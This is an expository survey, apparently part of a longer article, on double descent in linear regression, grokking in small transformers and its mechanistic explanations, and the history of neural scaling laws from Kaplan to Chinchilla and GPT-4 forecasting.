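With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also where gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, ends up if it starts from zero. This solution has two sources of error. First, n examples carry information about only n of the p directions in which the coefficients could point, and the solution is zero in all the others. A random set of n directions captures on average a fraction n/p of the signal, so the model misses r²·(1−n/p). Second, the solution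 fits the training noise, which costs s²·n/(p−n−1) on average. Together, for large n and p, these give

r²·(1−1/g) + s²/(g−1), for g above 1.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves both limits without assuming a bell curve. The table gives their values for r² = s² = 1. Its last column gives the excess error of ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, at the best penalty strength. For these values of r² and s², that error is (√(1+4g²) − 1)/(2g).

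| g = p/n | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Total excess error | With best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10.00 | 10.09 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

Noise causes the peak in error when the number of features, p, is close to the number of training examples, n. The examples then hardly vary in some direction, and finding the coefficient in that direction means dividing by a number close to zero. If the examples vary by 0.1, noise of size 1 can move the coefficient by 10. With many more features than examples, the model can spread the noise over all the features, so the noise affects predictions less. Variance therefore falls as the model grows past the threshold, contrary to the assumption behind the U-shaped error curve.

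In this example, the second descent never brings the error below what you would get by ignoring the data and always predicting zero. Above the threshold the total simplifies to 1 + 1/(g(g−1)), which is always greater than 1, while predicting zero gives an error of exactly 1. With a stronger signal of r² = 5, the lowest error above the threshold is about 3.5, at g ≈ 1.8. That beats the error of 5 from predicting zero but is still worse than the 1.00 at g = 0.5. As long as the features are isotropic and the model includes every relevant one, the best result always lies below the threshold.

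The table has no first descent either, because every model in it already contains all the relevant features, so adding more doesn't help. Hastie and colleagues also analyse cases where extra features add information. If small models leave out part of the signal, the lowest error can lie past the threshold. If every feature is a noisy reading of the same few hidden quantities, error can keep falling however many features are added. Photographs may be closer to this last case, since their thousands of pixels depend on a few objects and the light falling on them.

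More data can hurt here for the same reason as in translation. With the number of features fixed at 100, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 91 lowers g from 2 to 1.1 and raises the error from 1.5 to about 10. The error doesn't fall to 1 until there are 200 examples. Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this case.

The ridge column has no peak. Hastie and colleagues prove that, with isotropic features, the best penalty beats the unpenalized fit at every value of g. They also show that when n and p are large, cross-validation, which tests candidate penalties on held-out examples, finds a penalty that performs as well as the best one. The peak therefore comes from fitting noisy data exactly with a model that is barely large enough to do so. With hidden quantities, though, the best penalty shrinks to zero for very large models, so an exact fit becomes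 the best choice.

Linear regression explains only part of what networks do, because its features are fixed while a network learns its own. Hastie and colleagues note that the mathematical link between the two holds when training barely changes the weights, and that the results could differ considerably when the network learns its features.

### Who was surprised

Published theory and researchers' remarks both show that some statisticians and learning theorists had expected large models to overfit, though this evidence of surprise includes no dated forecasts. Trevor Hastie, the first author of the 2019 analysis with "surprises" in its title, also co-wrote the textbook that Belkin and colleagues quoted. The thesis *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) is subtitled "Textbooks Need an Update". An online commentary, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, called the effect one of the "most interesting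 and surprising recent results" in understanding machine learning.

The theorems did not rule out a second descent. They set upper limits on test error, and the tutorial *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes how these limits become too loose to be useful for large models. A limit of 100%, for example, is consistent with any error rate. People who predicted that large networks would perform badly were extrapolating from the U-shaped error curve they had seen in smaller models.

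*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) dates the first double descent curve to at least 1989, in work by Manfred Opper and colleagues, who studied learning with the tools of statistical physics. It lists further examples from 1990, 1991 and 1993. Loog, Viering and colleagues pointed out such precursors in *A brief prehistory of double descent* (2020), a letter to the journal that had published Belkin and colleagues' paper. Robert Duin, a researcher in pattern recognition, had found very similar curves on real data, and he and Marina Skurichina had shown that adding purely random features could improve a classifier whose error was at the peak. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), the post in which Nakkiran's team announced their results, calls the basic effect "not a novel observation".

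Belkin and colleagues give several reasons why most people had missed double descent. Classical statistics usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Statisticians who used more flexible models almost always regularized them, which flattens the peak in error. Random-feature models save computation only when there are far fewer features than examples, so few people tried them near the threshold. In neural networks, the peak appears only in a narrow range of model sizes, and early stopping hides it. These reasons are plausible, but Belkin and colleagues offered them after the fact and did not test them.

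Wilson says the physicists found the effect first. He also argues that it isn't special to deep networks and that decades-old theory accounts for it. His smallest example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty on each term that grows with the term's power. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly, much like Zhang and colleagues' networks. In his view, a model can safely be very flexible if it prefers simple solutions among those that fit.

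An old type of guarantee makes this precise. Before seeing the data, assign a probability to every model that training might produce, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. If P is the probability of the model that training actually produces, then with confidence 1−δ

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The formula does not include the number of models that training could have produced, so a model that compresses into a small file can count as simple, however many parameters it has. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, keeping the added term to 10 percentage points requires describing the trained network in about 1,400 bits, which is hard to do. Tighter versions, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, need fewer bits. Wilson cites one from 2022 that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

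This answers Zhang and colleagues' objection, since a network that has memorized random labels does not compress well and gets no useful guarantee. It does less to show that the second descent was foreseeable. The formula gives a good guarantee if the trained network is simple, but predicting the second descent also requires knowing that larger networks will turn out simpler, and Wilson calls the reason for that an open question. Belkin and colleagues pointed to the training algorithm's tendency to find small weights. Wilson doubts that this is essential, because researchers have drawn weights at random until they happened to fit the data, and the resulting networks generalized competitively. He also accepts that most of the field did not know the relevant theory or had not absorbed it. His argument therefore shows that a well-read person in 2016 need not have been astonished, even if many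 people were.

Engineers already believed that larger models were better, so they were surprised instead by the middle of the curve, where a larger network or dataset increases test error. OpenAI's *deep double descent*, a summary of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper, uses the word "surprisingly" only for the finding about data. Most engineers would not have seen the peak in their own work, because early stopping and regularization usually remove it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak also generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

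## Grokking, where a network generalizes long after memorizing

Nakkiran and colleagues saw test error fall a second time during training, but only when some training labels were wrong. Small networks that learn arithmetic from correct examples can show a much longer delay before they generalize. Such a network first learns to get every training example right, but it does no better than chance on new examples until it has trained for perhaps a hundred times as many steps. It then learns to answer nearly all of them. Researchers at OpenAI named this grokking, after Robert Heinlein's science-fiction word for understanding something so deeply that you merge with it.

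### The experiment

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a 97-hour clock, 90 + 10 = 3. For each operation, they made a table of the results for every pair of numbers, trained the network on a random part of the table and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the table.

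In the best-known run, the network learned division from half of the table, about 4,700 entries. It had about 400,000 parameters, ample room to memorize them. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the hidden entries stayed close to chance, about 1%, until step 100,000, and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the hidden entries rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall again. The researchers chose this run's settings to show how late generalization can come, and most of their other runs stopped at 100,000 steps.

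The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. For one operation, combining rearrangements of five objects, the team measured the median time to reach 99% accuracy on hidden entries. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, hiding one more percentage point lengthened that time by 40 to 50%; at that rate, hiding five more points would make it five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training entries hardly changed. When the network trained on much more of the table, training and test accuracy rose more or less together, so grokking appears mainly when the data are only just sufficient. With some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

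### How it was found

Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) quotes the team's leader, Alethea Power, telling a conference in September 2022 that "one day, we got lucky", and explaining that by lucky she meant forgetful. In this account, a team member went on vacation without stopping a run, and automatic tests later revealed the network's accuracy. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left several experiments running for days rather than hours and found the result when they came back. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* also describes the discovery as an accident but gives no source.

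The story that grokking was discovered by accident is probably true in outline, although the versions differ on whether there was one forgotten run or several and on how the team noticed. All of them rely on memory, and the appeal of an accidental discovery may have shaped them. But Power told hers in public, where colleagues could correct it, and hindsight distorts memories of what happened to a computer job less than memories of what people believed.

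If so, the accident is some evidence of surprise, because researchers who expected a late jump would have planned a long run to look for one. Power and colleagues wrote that practitioners were used to seeing only small gains in accuracy after test loss stopped improving. Nobody seems to have made a forecast about grokking beforehand.

### The algorithm the network learns

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

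1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which place it on a circle at angle wa. Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so counting up by 113 leads back to the same point.
2. It adds the angles of a and b with trigonometric identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
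4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

With only one value of k, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. But at k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

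Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

Quanta Magazine reports that a team at MIT found some networks using a second algorithm, which also places numbers on a circle but combines them differently. About 40% of the networks the team trained used some version of one of these two algorithms, and the team could not decipher the rest.

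*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that the network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication had at first seemed to need a messier algorithm that used every frequency, but the paper traces the mess to researchers' choice of mathematical tool. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that, to a network that sees only arbitrary symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is the same task as addition with the symbols renamed, so a careful reader could have predicted the result in 2022.

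### Progress before the jump

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly while the behaviour of interest still seems unchanged. Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, so they could go back through the training run and measure how much the network was already using them. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only those frequencies kept. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples with only those frequencies removed, and it stays low as long as the network relies on memorized answers.

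| Training passes | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | memorization | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | circuit formation | stays low | stays high | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | cleanup | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the second phase, the network gradually switched to the rotation method on the training examples, though neither its training loss nor its test loss showed the change. Its test loss dropped only in the third phase, as weight decay (the penalty on large weights) removed the memorized answers. The jump in accuracy came at the end of this process, which had taken thousands of passes.

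No one could have used these measures to foresee the jump, because you need the finished network to know which five frequencies to follow. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the change will come. Communications of the ACM reports that Irina Rish's team in Montreal looked for an earlier warning and found that training loss oscillated early in runs that later grokked. These oscillations might help predict whether a network will grok. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) studies whether the measured speeds of memorizing and generalizing predict the model size at which grokking begins.

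### Why generalization comes late

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between two circuits, or parts of the network. One memorizes the training examples, and the other computes the answer by a general rule.

A network gives each possible answer a score, and the further the right answer's score is ahead, the lower the loss. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart even after every training answer is correct, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. With weight decay, the quantity that training reduces is

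prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from small weights, and an efficient circuit gains ground when the two pressures balance.

The memorizing circuit needs more weight for each additional example, but the general circuit doesn't, so with enough data the general circuit needs less weight overall. The network learns the general circuit more slowly, so it memorizes first. It can then reduce its total weight by shifting weight from the memorizing circuit to the general one, and test accuracy jumps.

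The theory implies a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient than generalizing. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had grokked would stop generalizing if training continued on a small enough part of the same data, which they called ungrokking. In their experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero once the dataset was below a certain size, and that size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory implied. They also thought that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing circuits. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six clearly ended up with partial generalization, including one where test accuracy levelled off at 83%.

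An explanation that correctly predicts a new effect deserves more trust than one fitted only to known results. Ungrokking is good evidence of this kind, although the prediction and the result appeared in the same paper, so outsiders cannot verify that the prediction came first. The partial generalization is weaker evidence because the theory allowed it but did not require it.

The main gap in the theory is that it doesn't explain how grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (de Mello Koch and Ghosh, 2025), a network trained without weight decay fitted its training examples after about 5,000 steps and generalized at around 100,000. Nanda and colleagues' networks, by contrast, never grokked without some form of regularization. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete,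 and suspect that gradient descent also favours the more efficient circuit, though more slowly than weight decay does.

Rounding may also affect whether a network generalizes. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, should never give the right answer a probability of exactly 1, but a computer will round it to 1 once the score is far enough ahead. The loss is then zero, and its gradient can vanish even though there may be more to learn. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar credit grokking with prompting Prieto and colleagues in 2025 to identify numerical instabilities in softmax and develop a more stable alternative. If rounding stalls a run, its failure to generalize may be poor evidence of what the network could have learned.

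### Grokking on other kinds of data

Most people who train networks never see grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain why by looking at the overall size of a network's weights. Above a certain size, many settings of the weights fit the training data, but test error is lowest in a narrower range. A network that starts with weights above that range quickly finds a nearby solution that fits only the training data. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until the network generalizes. If the weights start at size w₀, the good range is near w₁ and weight decay has strength γ, this takes a time of about

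ln(w₀/w₁)/γ,

so halving the weight decay doubles the wait. In a simple test network, the delay followed this rule while the time to fit the training data stayed the same.

Standard starting weights are usually small enough to avoid grokking. When Liu and colleagues enlarged them and cut the training set of handwritten digits from 60,000 images to 1,000, test accuracy improved long after the network had fitted its training data. They made the starting weights six times larger to produce a weaker delay with film reviews, and produced another with measurements of molecules. They also nearly eliminated grokking on arithmetic by keeping the weights small throughout training.

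This shows that grokking also occurs outside arithmetic, but that other data need unusual settings to produce it. The theory explains less about arithmetic, where networks grok from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues argue that starting weights of a size suited to meaningless symbols are too large once the network has found a good way to represent the numbers.

Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues at Rice University found another kind of delay, in how image networks become robust to deliberate tampering, according to Communications of the ACM. They tested networks on pictures with tiny alterations designed to mislead the networks, and accuracy on these pictures improved late in training on every dataset they tried. Researchers had not seen grokking on the ordinary test pictures.

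### Grokking in language models

A large language model is trained on most of its text about once, so it has little opportunity to memorize by repetition. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nonetheless report grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining, and counted a training passage as memorized once the model's loss on it became and stayed low. They matched groups of passages with groups of similar test questions. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy jumped some time after the loss on the passages had levelled off, which they call local grokking. They found no single jump across the model's abilities.

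Part of this pattern comes from the method. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly every time, so accuracy within each group was bound to rise at about that time. They also focused on passages that the model had memorized early, which left more time for a delay to appear. A low loss on a passage may also reflect general skill with language instead of memorization.

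*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) also objects that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each copy before testing it, so it is unclear whether the delay came from pretraining alone. The 2026 study instead looks for delayed learning of grammar during pretraining, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. The OLMoE results show that a model acquires different skills at different times, but they are not good evidence that it first overfitted and later recovered.

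### Whether the puzzle is worth solving

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking, double descent and lottery tickets (small parts of a network that could have learned the task alone) rarely appear in real applications. Yet 389 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2024 mentioned at least one of them. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that grokking depends on small artificial datasets, that producing it elsewhere requires inflated starting weights, and that researchers have tried and failed to find it in realistic settings. They add that grokking looks less striking in graphs of loss than in graphs of accuracy.

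Grokking may go unnoticed in practice because practitioners stop training too soon. A model that fits its data in a day would need nearly three years to train for a thousand times as many steps. Hattie Zhou, a researcher at the University of Montreal and Apple, asked MIT Technology Review whether anyone can be confident that a model has finished learning. But Power and colleagues found that the delay before generalization shrinks as data become plentiful, so large models trained on vast amounts of text probably don't have many abilities that would emerge only with much longer training.

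Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying these effects, but object to explanations made to fit one puzzle. As a deliberately absurd example, they show that the count of a network's parameters that are prime after rounding can track its test performance in both double descent and grokking, but nobody could use that to train a better network. They want explanations that make risky predictions outside the setting that inspired them. Varma and colleagues' theory has done so within small algorithmic tasks. For realistic tasks, Varma and colleagues expect a model to have many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, whereas a sharp jump in test performance requires two distinct clusters of circuits with nothing in between.

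The argument for studying grokking anyway is that it is unusually easy to inspect. Researchers can reproduce it on a single graphics chip and have worked out in full some of the algorithms the networks learn, which makes it a good place to test general theories of learning. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that even a noisy estimate of which theories will prove useful can be better than chance, in response to the objection that nobody knows this in advance.

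## Scaling laws and how predictable the gains from size were

Double descent and grokking are exceptions. A large language model's loss on new text usually falls smoothly as the model, its dataset and its training compute grow. Before a large training run, researchers can often calculate how far the loss will fall by using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give loss as a function of size, data or compute. Some of these formulas have predicted results remarkably well, but one of them also led several companies to build models far too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

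### Fitting a power law to small runs

The simplest scaling law is a power law,

loss = k/N^a,

where N is the number of parameters and k and a are constants. Making the model ten times larger always divides the loss by the same number, 10^a. In logarithms the formula becomes ln(loss) = ln k − a·ln N, which is a straight line. A researcher can therefore train several small models, plot the logarithm of each one's loss against the logarithm of its size, and extend the best-fitting line to a size nobody has trained. Suppose that models with 100 million and 1 billion parameters reach losses of 2.83 and 2.38, a fall of 16%. Then a is about 0.075, and a model with 10 billion parameters should improve by another 16%, to about 2.0.

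Loss can't keep falling towards zero, because nobody could predict every next word of a text. More realistic formulas therefore add a constant E, the irreducible loss. Formulas with and without E can fit results from a narrow range of small models almost equally well, yet predict very different losses for a model a thousand times larger.

Most people in the field already believed that more data and larger models would help. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how much they did. At the Chinese company Baidu, they trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on subsets of each training set, starting small and roughly doubling the size each time. For each subset, they searched for the model size that worked best. The experiments used as much computing as a single graphics chip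 could do in about 50 years.

Error fell as a power law with the amount of training data in all four areas, which the researchers called surprising. The exponents were far from those theory had predicted, usually 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data. The measured exponent for image recognition was 0.31, so halving the error takes about nine times as much. For models that predict the next word, it was only 0.066, so halving the error takes almost 40,000 times as much. Better architectures reduced error at every data size but didn't increase the exponent.

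Hestness and colleagues also found that an experiment can be too small to show the trend. Image networks trained on fewer than about 25 photographs per category did no better than guessing, and the power law appeared only above that number.

### Kaplan's advice to favour size

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws to the loss of transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data, and the trends showed no sign of bending at the upper end. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

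Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute a larger model must be trained on less text. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data only as compute to the power 0.27, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

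They also warned in their paper that if data grew that slowly, loss would eventually fall below what their formula for data allowed, so at least one of the formulas had to fail. They estimated that this would happen at roughly a trillion parameters and 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. In 2021, DeepMind trained a model called Gopher with more than half that much compute.

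Companies mostly increased the size of their models rather than the amount of training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters, and reached a different conclusion. In their most direct test, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, and they tracked how that size moved as the budget grew. They also compared losses along whole training curves, and fitted one formula to all the final losses. All three methods implied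 that size and data should grow about equally fast, with exponents for size of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.46. Their formula was

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of training it on finite data.

To test the conclusion, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses for the two models:

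| Model | E | Size term, A/N^0.34 | Data term, B/D^0.28 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher's data term is almost five times its size term, which means it was trained on too little text. Chinchilla's total loss is 0.057 lower, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability about 6% higher than Gopher does. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

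Other changes may account for part of that improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to a better optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, and they caution that four times as much training text is more likely to include some of the test material. They had only two comparable runs at full scale, but their smaller experiments are consistent with the result. In one, they used the same compute to train a model of the size Kaplan's law recommended and one of the size their own law recommended, and the second model did better.

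The best evidence that Chinchilla surprised people is how companies had spent their training budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest earlier models, none of which was trained on more than 300 billion tokens. The companies had good reason to choose the right amount of data, although some may have just copied GPT-3. Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that the best model size grows more slowly than the dataset, and Kaplan and colleagues mentioned in their paper that this conflicted with their own result. The 2017 finding did not settle the question, because it came from older kinds of network and concerned which model best fits a given dataset, with no limit on compute.

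### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Researchers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so when they measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high and the loss was worse than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. Experiments have not supported this explanation, though it is plausible and *Agentic Large Language Models*, from 2026, still gives a similar one.

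In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the set-up one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table shows the exponent for model size on one of their two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
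| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate after warmup, with optimizer settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

Leaving out the output layer, which scores every possible next token, underestimates the computation by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues had also raised the learning rate from zero over about the first 1.6 billion tokens of every run. For small models, this warmup was as long as the ideal run or longer. These models needed extra text to get past it, so data seemed important at small budgets and its importance seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose. Small models also took too few training steps, because each step used half a million tokens. The learning-rate schedule made little difference, and the last row matches Chinchilla's exponent without lowering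 the learning rate during training.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, emphasize that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are a negligible part of a huge model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range, and left out the embeddings. The exponent for how optimal model size grows with compute was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they trained five tiny models, it was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

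The two explanations give different weight to parameter counting, partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size, the amount of text per step, and 0.73 after it. Porian and colleagues tried to explain the uncorrected figure, while Pearce and Song tried to explain the corrected one. Both groups trace the error to details that matter in small models but much less in large ones, which makes it dangerous to extrapolate from small to large. Kaplan and colleagues had left embeddings out of the parameter count because models of different depths then fell on a single line, which seemed a sound reason.

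### A mistake in Chinchilla's own formula

At a fixed compute budget, the Chinchilla formula gives the lowest loss when the size term times its exponent equals the data term times its exponent. For the Chinchilla model, these products are 0.028 and 0.046, so according to the published formula, even Chinchilla was too large and should have been trained on more text.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a graph in the Chinchilla paper. The paper's formula fitted these points badly, which explains why it implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter when the other two methods supported about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The Chinchilla paper also gave the exponent for model size an uncertainty range of 0.454 to 0.455.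 A range that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind team probably had fewer than 500.

There were two causes. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. One of the original team's lead members confirmed this. The published value of b was also rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

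Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. It gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the predicted advantage falls from 0.057 to 0.026. The two products for Chinchilla are now almost equal, both about 0.028, and the ideal ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter. The correction did not change the advice, but it removed the disagreement between the three methods.

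Many developers have since ignored the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. The 20-to-1 ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will run a model billions of times may prefer to overtrain a small one, because a small model costs less to run.

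The formula is still open to improvement. *Skaling* (2026) tests a revised version on existing collections of training runs. In one test, the revised formula's error on the most distant predictions was 1.57, compared with 9.82 for the Chinchilla formula. In another, the two were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46. The Chinchilla formula also fitted the known runs noticeably worse in the first test, while both formulas fitted them closely in the second.

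### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast the final loss of GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction, made shortly after the run began and without any of its partial results, was highly accurate. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own files, which GPT-4 had not trained on.

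The team also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows an accurate forecast for the third-easiest group and describes the forecasts for four other groups as almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

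OpenAI recorded the dates of these forecasts, but nobody outside the company could verify them, and OpenAI withheld the model's size and compute from the report. The HumanEval method also works only for problems that every smaller model can solve at least once in many attempts, because there is no success rate to extrapolate when small models never solve a problem.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

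On some tasks, even the direction of the trend was hard to predict. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $100,000 for a task on which larger models performed worse than smaller ones. According to the organizers' paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), entrants had to submit a dataset, argue that the task mattered and show results from GPT-3 models of different sizes. Eleven tasks won prizes.

Many of the declines did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that sufficiently large models began to improve again on six of the eleven prize tasks. Extrapolating the earlier declines would have given the wrong prediction for those tasks. With a single worked example in the prompt, the trend on every declining task became U-shaped or flat. Hindsight Neglect, one of the tasks, asks whether a bet was worth making given its odds, when the outcome may suggest the wrong answer. GPT-4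 reversed the decline on this task.

A newer case of more capable models doing worse has not reversed. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) applied different scoring rules to the same forecasts by language models. More capable models did better on the Brier score, which measures how far a stated probability was from what happened, but worse on a rule that scores the whole range of values a forecaster considers possible, because they were overconfident. Whether larger models forecast better therefore depends partly on the scoring rule.

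### From loss to task scores

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, much as steady economic growth does not show which technologies produce it. Later work has found some of the reasons abilities are hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probabilities models give to wrong answers. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% will choose it if the other three options have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them has 40%. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

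Loss is still highly informative about ability. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same mix of text had similar abilities whenever they had the same loss, even if their sizes or architectures differed. But the relationship between loss and score varied widely between tasks, and on some tasks a lower loss could accompany a lower score.

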